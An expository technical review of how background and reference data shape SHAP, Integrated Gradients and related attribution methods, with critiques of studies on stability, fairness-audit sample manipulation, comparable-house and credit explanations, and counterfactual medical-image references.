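People who receive an explanation often see only a ranked list of the top few features. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much that list changes between repeated runs. They used four datasets and five kinds of model, from single decision trees to neural networks. In their main tests, they explained each test case five times with 100 background rows and compared all ten pairs of runs.

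Retraining a model with different random starting values changes it slightly, which can also change its explanations. To separate this effect from that of background sampling, Hwang and colleagues redrew the background rows while keeping the trained model fixed, then retrained the model while keeping the explanation settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, while redrawing the background rows caused more on the two large ones.

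The separation was incomplete because their software also samples combinations of features, and their settings did not fully control that sampling. The problem mainly affects German Credit, whose 16 features have 65,536 combinations. The other datasets have at most ten features, so the software could evaluate every combination.

They measured disagreement in three ways: the straight-line distance between two lists of scores, the overlap between the two sets of top-three features, and the similarity of the full rankings, with the top places weighted most. To judge whether a disagreement was large, they compared it with disagreements between randomly generated scores or rankings. The table gives results for FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data, with randomly drawn background rows.

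| Dataset | Cases | Features | Pairs of runs with different top-three sets | Pairs with a different top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% |
| ACS Income (Virginia) | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% |

Almost none of the pairs exceeded the random benchmark for straight-line distance. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, since small changes in the scores can reorder features whose scores are close. But part of the contrast between the two measures comes from their benchmarks. Replacing one of the top three features is enough to exceed the benchmark for overlap, while the benchmark for distance is as large as the typical gap between two random divisions of the same total. The figures for the top feature don't depend on any benchmark, and they show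 a serious problem on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, where the five runs did not all agree on the most important feature for 67.7% of test cases.

The explanation for a confident prediction can be unstable. The model gave one German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, but no feature ranked in the top three in more than three of the five runs. Credit history's rank ranged from third to eleventh. This applicant was an extreme case. The median applicant had three features that ranked in the top three in at least four runs.

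### How many background rows are enough

In *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression*, Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues (2024) give a rule of thumb for random sampling, with 100 rows for a relative error of 10% and 10,000 rows for 1%. This is far too few rows when positive and negative attributions cancel. In the bike-rental forecast, the attributions to the hour have a standard deviation of 130 and an average near 3, so a standard error of 10% of that average would take more than 100,000 rows.

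Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested how the size of the background sample affects SHAP explanations, using records of 44,918 intensive-care admissions. They trained a neural network to predict which patients would die, then drw 100 random background sets of each size and explained the same patients with every set. For each feature, they calculated the variance of its absolute attributions across background sets and summed it over the patients. They also ranked the features by total importance and compared the rankings using two scores. The order score measures whether features adjacent in one ranking are also adjacent in another, and the group score measures whether the same features fall in each quarter of the ranking. Both equal 1 for identical rankings.

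| Background rows | Variance for age | Order score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 153.31 | 0.432 | 0.868 |
| 500 | 22.16 | 0.557 | 0.904 |
| 1,000 | 11.21 | 0.644 | 0.924 |

Even with 1,000 rows, the exact order often changed, especially in the middle of the ranking. The second quarter of the ranking had an order score of 0.476, compared with 0.657 for the most important features and 0.818 for the least important. Yuan and colleagues did not find an optimal number of rows and recommend using as many as the computing budget allows. Hwang and colleagues also found that adding rows reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the share of pairs with different top-three sets fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600.

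Some studies find that small background samples are enough, but this may hold only for average attributions. *Reactivity-Informed Machine Learning for Performance Prediction and Design Space Exploration* (2026), which models a type of cement made from slag, compared backgrounds of 50, 100, 150 and 200 rows and found that the size of the attributions and the ranking of the features barely changed. These were absolute attributions averaged over a whole test set and then over ten random divisions of the data, and such averages can be stable even when the explanation of a single case still varies.

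For a single case, an analyst can estimate the number of rows from a pilot sample. Rearranging the interval formula gives

$$N = \left(\frac{1.96\, s_i}{h}\right)^2,$$

where $h$ is the largest acceptable margin of error. To know the hour's attribution to within 5 rentals, with a standard deviation of 130, the analyst needs about 2,600 references.

Baniecki and colleagues select background rows so that averages over the subset stay close to averages over the full dataset for a broad range of smooth functions. This method often matched the error of random sampling while using only a third to half as many rows. When Hwang and colleagues tried it on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top feature still differed in 32.0% of pairs, down from 42.9%.

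K-means, another common shortcut, summarizes the data by the centers of clusters. Repeated runs agreed much more closely with each other, but their explanations often differed from the one based on the full training data, because the cluster centers are a different set of references. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89% of the K-means explanations had a different set of top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for random rows.

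Sampling may be unnecessary for models built from decision trees. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes an algorithm that records which of a tree's tests each row passes and calculates the Shapley values from these patterns. It explained 3 million predictions against 5 million background rows in 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU, while the fastest earlier method took 44 minutes. The bike-rental model consists of decision trees, so an analyst could use every available row and remove the sampling error, though the hour's positive and negative attributions would still cancel.

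### Choosing rows to hide the role of sex or race

Laberge and colleagues showed that a company can exploit the variation between random samples. They imagine an auditor who finds that a company's model gives women lower scores than men on average. The company replies that the gap comes from legitimate factors that differ between the sexes. To check, the auditor averages Shapley values over many comparisons between women and men. By completeness, the attributions add up to the gap in average scores, and the attribution for sex measures how much of the gap comes from the model's direct use of sex.

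The company does not want to hand over all its records, so it supplies a sample of real women and real men. It draws the women at random but favors men whose records make sex look unimportant. The sample's scores can still look normal because two men can have the same score for different reasons. One man's score may depend heavily on his being male, while another's depends mostly on his experience. Including too many men of the second kind makes the attribution for sex misleadingly small.

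Laberge and colleagues ran 46 such attacks, with samples of 200 rows, on four datasets often used in fairness research. The median attack reduced the attribution of the sensitive feature by about 90% on records of criminal reoffending, where the feature was race, and on a bank's marketing data, where it was age. The median reduction was about 50% on census income data and on data about crime in US communities. In one census example, gender fell from the strongest negative attribution to sixth place. The attacks did not change the model. An auditor who reran SHAP on the supplied rows would get the same misleading result, so reproducing an explanation does not prove that the sample was fair.

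The auditor in these experiments also had the model's scores for everyone in the data, and used two statistical tests to compare them with the scores of the supplied rows. The tests raised false alarms in at most 5% of honest samples, but they consistently missed the manipulation because they examined only the scores, and the company had chosen rows whose score distribution was close to that of the full data. An earlier attack, which altered records instead of selecting among real ones, was regularly detected.

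An auditor with more access can compare the features as well as the scores. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025), which covers manipulated samples in fairness audits generally, treats a sample as suspect if it fails any of several tests for matching the full data. Checking each feature separately may miss manipulation that lies in unusual combinations of ordinary values. As a simpler safeguard, the auditor can draw the rows or run the calculation on all the records at the company's premises. If the company must supply samples, the auditor can ask for a fresh random draw under supervision and check whether the attributions from the two samples differ by more than their confidence intervals allow.

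Laberge and colleagues designed the attack to hide one sensitive feature at a time, and it applies to marginal Shapley values, not conditional ones.

### When the choice of rows matters little

Lee, Fonseca and Stoyanovich (2026), in *RelShap*, are less concerned about where the references come from. Their method excludes composite inputs that break the rules of a database, such as a 35-year-old whose life stage is "older". They expect the choice between the training data and the full dataset as the source of references to have "negligible impact" as long as the two have similar distributions. They assume this similarity in their own experiments and cite the attack by Laberge and colleagues as a case where the distributions differ.

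Two of the three, Lee and Stoyanovich, also worked on the study in which repeated runs disagreed about the top feature. The two positions are compatible because they concern different numbers of rows. Two large datasets with the same distribution have nearly the same average attributions, but two small random samples from that distribution may not. For the hour in the bike-rental forecast, the attributions from two random sets of 100 references would typically differ by about 18 rentals, and those from two sets of 10,000 by about 1.8.

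Lee and colleagues are therefore right about large sets of references that nobody has selected with the result in mind, although two features with almost equal attributions may still swap ranks. The warning from Laberge and colleagues applies when the sample is small and whoever chooses it benefits from a particular result. In their attack, the scores of the chosen rows had almost the right distribution, but the rows themselves did not. The choice of rows can be ignored only if the distributions match in the combinations of features that affect the attributions, and an auditor who sees only the model's scores cannot check that.

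## Pairing each case with a real comparison case: house prices and credit

A single real case can also serve as the reference, so readers can look up exactly what the comparison was. Real estate agents value homes in a similar way, starting from the price of a comparable home that sold recently and adjusting it for each remaining difference. In *From Abstract to Actionable*, published in February 2025, Jiaxin Xu, Hung Chau and Angela Burden turn this practice into an attribution method called *Pairwise Shapley Values*. Chau and Burden work at Zillow, an American property company where Xu was an intern.

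### Explaining one house by another

The method is Baseline Shapley with another house from the data as the reference. An agent's valuation starts from the price at which the reference house sold, while this method starts from the model's predicted price for that house. The attributions therefore explain why the model predicts a higher price for one house than for another.

Suppose a model predicts a house's price by multiplying its floor area by a price per square foot, which is $200 in one neighborhood and $400 in another. The house whose prediction we want to explain has 1,500 square feet and is in the cheaper neighborhood, so the model predicts $300,000.

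| Reference house | Predicted price | Difference to divide | Floor area | Neighborhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 sq ft, cheaper neighborhood | $400,000 | −$100,000 | −$100,000 | 0 |
| 1,500 sq ft, dearer neighborhood | $600,000 | −$300,000 | 0 | −$300,000 |
| 2,000 sq ft, dearer neighborhood | $800,000 | −$500,000 | −$150,000 | −$350,000 |

In the last row, losing 500 square feet lowers the price by $200,000 if the square footage switches first, when the rate is $400 per square foot, and by $100,000 if it switches second, when the rate is $200. The average is $150,000.

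A feature with the same value in both houses receives zero, but that value still affects the other attributions. The first and third references both have 500 more square feet than the explained house, but area receives −$100,000 when the houses share the cheaper neighborhood and −$150,000 when they don't. If the houses differ in only one feature, that feature receives the whole difference in predicted price, by completeness.

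Swapping the two houses reverses every sign. As before, let $z(S)$ be the composite input that takes the features in $S$ from the explained house $x$ and the rest from the reference $x'$. In the swapped comparison, a composite that takes the features in $T$ from $x'$ and the rest from $x$ is the same input as $z(N \setminus T)$. When feature $i$ joins $T$, the output changes by

$$f\big(z(N \setminus (T \cup \{i\}))\big) - f\big(z(N \setminus T)\big) = -\big[f(z(S \cup \{i\})) - f(z(S))\big], \qquad S = N \setminus (T \cup \{i\}).$$

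This is the negative of $i$'s marginal contribution to $S$ in the original comparison. $S$ has $d - |T| - 1$ features, so the Shapley formula gives $S$ and $T$ the same weight, and $\phi_i(x', x) = -\phi_i(x, x')$. If area contributes -$150,000 when the smaller house is compared with the larger one, it contributes +$150,000 when the comparison is reversed.

These properties make the explanations easy to read, but they hold for any single reference, including an all-zero one, so they are not a reason to prefer a real house.

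### Results for King County

Xu and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on home sales in King County, Washington, from January 2020 to October 2023. Its median error on sales from December 2023 was 10.6%. They compared three rules for pairing each house with another: a random house, a similar one, and one comparable by an appraiser's criteria.

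For one house of 1,360 square feet, marginal SHAP attributed −$97,000 to the floor area and conditional SHAP attributed −$316,000. The owner can't tell from either figure which floor area 1,360 was compared with. When the reference is a comparable home, the owner can check each difference. The house had 430 fewer square feet than that home, which contributed −$27,000, and traffic noise two levels lower, which contributed $38,000.

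To compare methods across houses, Xu and colleagues converted the attributions for floor area into dollars per square foot. For a pair, they divided the attribution by the difference in area. Ordinary SHAP doesn't use pairs, so they took two explained houses, subtracted one attribution from the other and divided the result by the difference in area.

| Method | Mean, $ per sq ft | Standard deviation |
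|---|---|---|
| All-zero reference | 94.7 | 249.8 |
| Marginal SHAP | 172.1 | 238.7 |
| Conditional SHAP | 233.6 | 244.0 |
| Pairwise, random house | 190.5 | 135.2 |
| Pairwise, similar house | 188.9 | 138.9 |
| Pairwise, comparable house | 189.0 | 138.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the method is robust to the pairing rule, reporting that a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares whole distributions, found no significant differences among the three rules. Their table contradicts this, with p-values of 0.0184 for similar against comparable houses, 0.00041 for random against comparable, and 0.00016 for random against similar. All three are below the usual limit of 0.05, and the two that involve random houses remain significant after correcting for three comparisons. The distributions may still be close, because their means are less than $2 apart and a p-value does not measure the size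 of a difference.

Even identical distributions would not show that the choice of rule is harmless. Suppose one rule gives two houses $100 and $300 per square foot, and another gives them $300 and $100. The distributions match, but each owner's explanation depends on the rule. The standard deviations are large enough to allow such differences. The 1,360-square-foot house received only about $63 per square foot, a third of the average. A better test would be to explain each house under all three rules and measure how much its attributions change, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

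### Tests that favor pairs

In another test, Xu and colleagues changed only the floor area of 500 houses, by up to 250 square feet in steps of 50, and checked whether each method attributed the whole change in predicted price to floor area. The pairwise method always did, while marginal and conditional SHAP spread some of the change over other features. But the pairwise method passes by construction, because the two houses in each pair differ only in floor area. The test also gives no information about the three rules, because the reference was an altered copy of the explained house, not a house that one of the rules had selected.

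The test of expected signs is more informative, but it also favors pairwise methods. More floor area and a higher building grade should raise the price, and more traffic noise should lower it. The pairwise methods matched these expectations most often for all three features. Where two houses had the same value for a feature, the expected answer was zero, which the pairwise method always gives.

The conversion to dollars per square foot puts ordinary SHAP at a further disadvantage. In the two-neighborhood model, the fixed reference is an average house of 2,000 square feet at $300 per square foot. A house of 1,500 square feet at $200 per square foot receives −$125,000 for its area, and one of 1,510 square feet at $400 receives −$171,500. The second house is 10 square feet larger, but its attribution is $46,500 lower, or −$4,650 per extra square foot. Both attributions are correct, and extra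 space never lowers the price in this model. The negative figure arises because the houses also differ in price per square foot, and the conversion divides the effect of that difference by only 10 square feet. Pairing the two houses directly gives $300 per square foot. This effect could also account for much of ordinary SHAP's larger spread in the table.

Even a fair test of signs would measure whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the model. If the forest had wrongly learned that larger homes in some district are cheaper, a faithful explanation would show the wrong sign and score worse. Xu and colleagues also take the high rate of expected signs as evidence that the model learned sensible relationships. That is reasonable if the explanations are already known to be faithful, but the same result can't establish both that the explanations are faithful and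 that the model learned sensible relationships.

Pairing more similar houses did seem to make the signs of the attributions more regular. For five features expected to raise the price, Xu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the two houses' difference in a feature and that feature's attribution. For bathrooms, the correlation rose from 0.36 among the least similar pairs to 0.71 among pairs with similarity scores of 0.8–0.9, then fell to 0.65 among pairs with scores above 0.9. It also fell among these closest pairs for the other four features. Perhaps such houses differ so little that small irregularities in the forest determine the sign, in which case the closest match is not always the best one.

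The pairwise method took 0.08 seconds per house, compared with 1.83 for marginal SHAP and 1.71 for conditional SHAP. An all-zero reference also took 0.08 seconds, so the speed comes from using one reference instead of 100. TreeSHAP, a version of SHAP built for decision trees, took 0.19 seconds.

### Rejected applicants and their accepted neighbors

A lender can choose the accepted borrower it compares with a rejected one in several ways. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), who worked at the lender Wells Fargo, describe the options in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*. Lenders commonly compare every applicant with one profile with values at or near the maximum, although Nair and colleagues consider medians more reasonable. Another option is the nearest point on the decision boundary, which shows an applicant the smallest change that would be enough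 for approval. But the boundary is an estimate, and a lender may struggle to justify a different reference for each customer. A third option is the nearest point that the applicant can reach by changing only some features, such as those easiest to change. They leave the choice open because their formula works with any reference.

Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, use real neighbors instead. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP, came from J.P. Morgan's AI research group and works as follows:

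1. Convert every feature to its percentile in the training data, so that income and the number of accounts are on the same scale.
2. Find the 100 training cases closest to the rejected applicant among those the model would accept, where distance is the sum of the percentile differences.
3. Calculate marginal Shapley values with these 100 cases as the background data.
4. For each feature, compare the applicant's value with the neighbors' average, and report whether the applicant should raise or lower it.

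The last step is necessary because a Shapley value doesn't show which way a feature should change. Two rejected applicants can receive the same attribution for a feature even if one has to raise it and the other has to lower it.

Albini and colleagues tested whether the explanations would help someone reverse a decision. They simulated a user who changed only the top few features that counted against the user, in the suggested directions and by random relative amounts, until the model's decision flipped. They measured the change required as the total shift in percentiles. Their datasets were HELOC, which contains applications for credit secured on a home, Lending Club loans, and wine quality, with up to 4,000 rejected cases from each.

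The table compares Counterfactual SHAP with the strongest competing method, which draws its background data from all the cases that received the other decision. Each score is the percentage of cases in which Counterfactual SHAP led to a smaller change, minus the percentage in which it led to a larger one. The column headings give the number of features the user may change.

| Neighbors | HELOC, 1 | HELOC, 5 | Lending Club, 1 | Lending Club, 5 | Wine, 1 | Wine, 5 |
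|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −8.6 | −31.7 | −28.0 | 8.0 | −0.4 | 8.5 |
| 10 | −1.9 | 5.3 | −14.0 | 21.6 | 9.6 | 19.1 |
| 100 | −1.0 | 6.4 | −7.8 | 17.1 | 7.9 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | −0.7 | 3.7 | −1.2 | 7.7 | 0.7 | −37.0 |

Albini and colleagues report that their method beats the alternatives on all three datasets. With 100 neighbors, this is true if the user may change at least two features. If the user may change only one feature, the scores on both credit datasets are negative for every number of neighbors they tried. An applicant who learns only the main reason for a refusal would do slightly better with a comparison against all accepted applicants.

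The first row also bears on Pairwise Shapley Values, which use a single neighbor. One comparison case is easier to picture than a hundred, but in the credit tests, one neighbor almost always gave much worse guidance than 10 or 100. Albini and colleagues suggest that a single point describes the decision boundary poorly. Any feature on which the applicant matches that one neighbor also receives zero, so the simulated user never tries to change it.

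Part of the improvement may come from the directions of change rather than the attributions. Counterfactual SHAP set directions separately for each applicant, while the rival methods gave each feature a single direction for all applicants, based on its correlation with the outcome. With 1,000 neighbors from a training set of 3,428 wines, the references must have included a large share of the wines with the other decision. The attributions should then have been close to the rival's, but the score was −37, which suggests that the directions had a strong effect. Giving both methods the same directions would separate the two effects. The test also used a simulated user instead of real applicants, and this user can change each feature without affecting the others.

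Albini and colleagues also tested neutral references by moving each neighbor along the line toward the applicant until it reached the decision boundary. The average output of the references then almost equaled the passing threshold. The results hardly changed, so in this test it made little difference whether the references were exactly neutral or simply nearby cases on the other side of the boundary.

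### When a close match removes the reason

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, show that comparing an applicant with similar people can hide the effect of what they have in common. In simulated credit records, one rejected applicant had a recent serious delinquency (a badly overdue payment) and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. The delinquency contributed most to the gap in scores between this applicant and a broad sample of applicants who had only just passed. Sudjianto and Burakov then used the same model to compare the same applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar. These people used 27% of their revolving credit on average, and revolving credit use became the main factor.

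Both answers are correct. The second explains why this applicant failed when others with missed payments passed, and it may be more useful, since nobody can erase a missed payment. But it gives less weight to the missed payments because the comparison group shares them, just as comparing a house with another in the same neighborhood removes location from the explanation. A lender could make its model appear to give a factor little weight by choosing comparison cases that closely match the applicant on that factor.

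One remedy is to match on everything except the factor being assessed. Sudjianto and Burakov do this for a different quantity, *conditional weight of evidence*, which measures how much knowing a factor changes the odds of default when the rest of the record is already known. Suppose that, among applicants who match on everything but their use of revolving credit, 10% default. If the probability rises to 20% once the lender also knows this applicant's use of revolving credit, the odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. The weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of that factor, 0.81.

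These values need not sum to any particular total. If a file records the same delinquency twice, each record receives zero because the other already contains the information. Sudjianto and Burakov also stress that the measure does not supply reasons for a refusal, which must explain the difference in scores between the applicant and the passing applicants chosen for comparison.

### Matching whole groups

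The methods so far choose references for each case separately, so many applicants may share the same few neighbors. You, Bian and Cao (2024), in *Joint Distribution-Informed Shapley Values for Sparse Counterfactual Explanations*, instead match a whole group of explained inputs with a whole group of references. The references are counterfactuals, versions of the inputs or other cases for which the model gives the desired output. The matching minimizes

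$$\sum_{i,j} p_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - r_j \rVert^2,$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the weight that pairs input $x_i$ with reference $r_j$. Every input has to use up its whole weight, and no reference can supply more than its own. This is *optimal transport*, the technique that also appears in the generative methods for images.

A match that suits the group can be a poor one for an individual. Suppose two rejected applicants earn $30,000 and $40,000, and two references earn $45,000 and $60,000. Both applicants are closest to the $45,000 reference, but optimal transport assigns it to only one of them. Here it chooses the pairing with the smallest sum of squared income differences. In thousands of dollars, pairing 30 with 45 and 40 with 60 gives 15² + 20² = 625, while the other pairing gives 30² + 5² = 925. The applicant earning $40,000 is therefore paired with the $60,000 reference, although the other reference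 earns only $5,000 more than the applicant.

You and colleagues used the attributions to decide which features to change first, and took the new values from the matched references. The table shows the average number of changes needed to reach 80% of the counterfactuals' effect on the model's outputs. A dash means the method never reached 80%.

| Dataset | Random matching | Equal weight for every pair | Optimal transport |
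|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | – | – | 1.70 |
| HELOC | 2.73 | – | 2.35 |
| Criminal reoffending | 2.58 | 2.80 | 1.25 |
| Hotel bookings | 10.63 | 7.01 | 2.50 |

Matching clearly helped here, unlike with the noise images that Kavak and Wachinger tested. But in each column the same matching determined both the attributions and the replacement values, so a bad match could have worsened the results through either. You and colleagues tested optimal transport for the replacement values alone, but with attributions calculated against the training data instead of the counterfactuals. To isolate the effect on attributions, they would need to keep the counterfactuals and replacement values fixed and change only the matching used to calculate the attribution scores.

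### Different questions, and cases with no close match

Each pairing policy answers a different question, and an unusual case exposes the differences most clearly.

| Reference | Question it addresses | Reference for an unusual case |
|---|---|---|
| A random case | How does this case differ from an arbitrary one? | Probably a distant case |
| The most similar case | What separates this case from its nearest neighbor? | The least distant case, however far away |
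| A comparable case | What separates this case from one an expert would accept as similar? | Perhaps none, unless the expert relaxes the criteria |
| The 100 nearest cases with the other decision | What separates this applicant from similar people who were accepted? | 100 cases that may not be similar |
| Optimal transport | Which differences remain when the whole group is matched as closely as possible? | Whatever reference makes the total cost lowest |

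Xu and colleagues acknowledge that outliers may have no suitable comparison and that explanations for them may be less reliable. A search for the nearest case always finds one, however poor the match. If the nearest match for a mansion of 12,000 square feet is an ordinary house of 4,000, the attributions still add up to the difference in predicted price, so the owner can't tell from them that the comparison is poor.

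Searching only a sample of the training data can make matches worse. Albini and colleagues looked for neighbors in a random sample of at most 10,000 training cases, which for Lending Club left out about 99% of the 961,326 available. Unusual applicants have few good matches, so sampling is most likely to leave them without one.

The measure of similarity also matters, especially for explaining anomalies. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background data for each anomaly by weighted cosine similarity, which compares the proportions between features and ignores their overall size. If a building uses exactly twice its normal electricity in every hour, its record perfectly matches that of a normal day, and the comparison reveals the excess. Ordinary distance might select another day of heavy use, which would hide the excess.

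Generating references removes the need to find a similar real case. In *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021) let the user specify an output. Their method then takes the training cases with the closest outputs and alters them until the model gives roughly the specified output. For California house prices, they chose the lowest price in the training data, and nearly all the attributions were positive amounts added to the price of the cheapest homes. The method also works for a mansion, because the references don't have to resemble it. But the mansion's owner learns little about how it differs from other large houses, and can't look up the altered cases because they are no longer real homes.

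Statisticians who match patients in medical studies often set a maximum distance, called a caliper, and leave out patients who have no match within it. An attribution tool could likewise give no explanation for a house that has no close match. A lender in the United States can't leave out a rejected applicant, who still has a right to reasons. It could instead compare the applicant with a broader group, such as everyone who only just passed, and tell the applicant that the comparison has changed.

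## Counterfactual images as references for medical scans

A diseased scan may have no close match among other people's scans, because bodies differ in size, shape and position. The ideal reference would be a healthy scan of the same patient, so that only the disease differs. Such a scan rarely exists, but a generative model can imitate one, and the result is called a counterfactual. In *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) test generated counterfactuals as references for Integrated Gradients and argue that they suit medical images better than black, blurred or noise images do.

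### When a dark area is the disease

Doctors diagnose swallowing disorders with manometry, which uses a catheter to map pressure in the esophagus during a swallow. In some disorders the muscles contract weakly or not at all, so the disease appears as an area of low pressure. An all-zero map therefore resembles a severe case more than it resembles missing information.

Suppose a classifier takes the pressure $p$ at one spot, on a scale from 0 to 1, and outputs a disease score of $f = 1 - p$. A patient with a pressure of 0.1 there scores 0.9. The all-zero map scores 1, so using it as the reference gives the spot an attribution of −0.1, as if the spot counted against the diagnosis. A healthy esophagus with a pressure of 0.8 scores 0.2, so using it as the reference gives the spot an attribution of 0.7. A doctor who wants to know why the model found a disorder needs the attribution based on the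 healthy reference.

A pneumothorax, in which air collects between the lung and the chest wall, can appear as a dark region on an X-ray. Dark pixels receive little or no credit against a black reference. Brain tumors are less of a problem because a contrast agent makes most of them bright in the MRI scans that Geiger and colleagues used.

*Semantic missingness* is a proposed set of three conditions for a medical reference. The model should find almost no evidence of the disease in it, it should look like a plausible scan, and it should be close to the scan being explained. A black image meets at most the first condition. A scan of another, healthy person can meet the first two, but usually not the third.

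### Two ways to generate a healthy scan

The first generator is a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses a scan into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the scan from it. Geiger and colleagues encode the diseased scan, then adjust the code in small steps to raise the classifier's probability that the decoded image is healthy. They stop when this probability reaches 99%, or after 50 steps. Their formula includes a penalty for moving away from the original scan, but they set it to zero because the search already starts from a close copy.

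The second generator is a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Geiger and colleagues add enough noise to the diseased scan to hide its detail but not its coarse structure. The model then removes the noise, guided by a "healthy" label. Neither step uses the classifier. Afterward, the researchers restore the original pixels wherever the model made only slight changes.

Training on the X-rays took about 41 hours for the diffusion model and about one hour for the autoencoder. Once trained, each model produced a counterfactual in less than three seconds on average.

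### Scores on three kinds of scan

Geiger and colleagues trained one classifier for each kind of scan and computed attributions for 80 manometry maps, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain MRI scans. All the scans showed disease, and each came with an outline of the diseased area. The team measured the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outline and the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which is 1 if every pixel inside the outline ranks above every pixel outside it in attribution.

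| Reference | Outside, manometry | Outside, X-ray | Outside, MRI | PR-AUC, manometry | PR-AUC, X-ray | PR-AUC, MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85% | 92% | 65% | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| White | 88% | 90% | 84% | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Blurred scan | 89% | 87% | 81% | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| Uniform noise | 92% | 94% | 82% | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 50 training scans | 83% | 92% | 75% | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
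| 50 healthy training scans | 82% | 92% | 74% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.37 |
| Diffusion counterfactual | 75% | 85% | 60% | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Autoencoder counterfactual | 72% | 88% | 61% | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

The counterfactuals did best overall, although their lead on the X-rays was small. A third measure, the mean squared difference between the attribution map and the outline, gave a similar result. Averaging over 50 counterfactuals made little difference compared with using one. Even with the best reference, at least 60% of the attribution fell outside the diseased area.

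The scores for black and white only partly support the argument that black is a poor reference when disease appears dark. Black did much better than white on the MRI scans, where tumors are bright, and slightly worse on the X-rays, where disease can be dark. But it also did slightly better than white on manometry, where low pressure can indicate disease and black should do worst.

Using only healthy training scans as references, instead of a random selection, hardly helped. Resemblance to the patient's scan seems to matter more. Geiger and colleagues did not try the healthy scan closest to each patient's, so they can't tell whether a closely matched real scan would work as well as a generated one.

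Another of their comparisons suggests that the autoencoder's reconstruction errors may improve its scores. An autoencoder never rebuilds a scan exactly, so the difference between a scan and its counterfactual includes these errors as well as the change toward health. Geiger and colleagues also tested a version of Latent Integrated Gradients, a method by Amil Dravid and colleagues. It uses the same counterfactual as the reference but explains the rebuilt scan instead of the real one, which removes the reconstruction errors from the difference. With this version, the share of attribution outside the outline rose from 61% to 84% on MRI scans and from 72% to 80% on manometry.

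Perhaps the classifier's gradients are less useful on rebuilt scans. The autoencoder may also reproduce tumors poorly, and its errors would then highlight the tumor even if the scan weren't altered to look healthier. Using the plain reconstruction as the reference would separate the two explanations.

### A bound that works for any reference

Geiger and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let $x^*$ be the true counterfactual, which is identical to the explained scan $x$ except in the diseased pixels. All other pixels match, so they receive zero. For any other reference $x'$, they prove that

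$$\lVert \mathrm{IG}(x, x') - \mathrm{IG}(x, x^*)\rVert \le \left(\frac{L}{2}\lVert x - x^*\rVert + G\right)\lVert x' - x^*\rVert.$$

The double bars denote straight-line distance. $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change from one image to another, and $G$ is the largest gradient of any pixel along the lines. As the reference approaches the true counterfactual, the right-hand side falls to zero, so the attributions approach those from the true counterfactual.

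To see why, let $A(x')$ be the average gradient on the line from $x'$ to $x$. The attributions are $x - x'$ times $A(x')$, pixel by pixel, and the difference between the two sets of attributions is

$$(x - x^*)\,\big(A(x') - A(x^*)\big) + (x^* - x')\,A(x').$$

At position $\alpha$, the lines from the two references are $(1-\alpha)\lVert x' - x^*\rVert$ apart, so the gradients there differ by at most $L$ times that distance. Averaging over $\alpha$ gives the factor of 1/2 in the bound. The second term is at most $G\lVert x' - x^*\rVert$, because no gradient exceeds $G$.

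The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on $x^*$ being healthy. If a black image replaces $x^*$, the same steps prove that references close to black give attributions close to those from black. The bound shows that Integrated Gradients responds smoothly to changes in the reference, but it doesn't show that the true counterfactual is the right reference, which is an assumption.

A smaller bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error. In a linear model, the error for pixel $i$ is $w_i(x^*_i - x'_i)$. Suppose the model ignores one pixel and gives another a weight of 5. A reference that is off by 1 in just the ignored pixel produces no error. A reference that is off by 0.2 in just the other pixel is five times closer to $x^*$ but produces an error of 1.

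To test the relationship, Geiger and colleagues inserted a tumor-shaped object into a random half of a set of healthy MRI scans and trained a classifier to detect it. The exact counterfactual for each altered scan is the original scan. As they moved the reference step by step from the original scan, through the generated counterfactuals, to a black image, the scores gradually got worse.

The test has an advantage over the hospital data because the object is the only systematic difference between the two classes, so the classifier has to rely on it. But using the exact counterfactual as the reference would give no attribution outside the object even if the classifier's weights were random. All the other pixels are identical in the two scans, so the perfect score on this measure can't be used to judge whether the map describes the model.

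### When the classifier looks at the chest drain

Scoring maps against outlines assumes that the model relies on the same regions a doctor would. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax by inserting a drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, built a training set in which 75% of the pneumothorax cases had a drain and 75% of the other cases did not. They measured how often a standard network ranked a patient with the disease above one without it, which guessing would do 50% of the time. The network did so more than 99% of the time when only the diseased patients had drains, but 23% of the time when only the healthy ones did.

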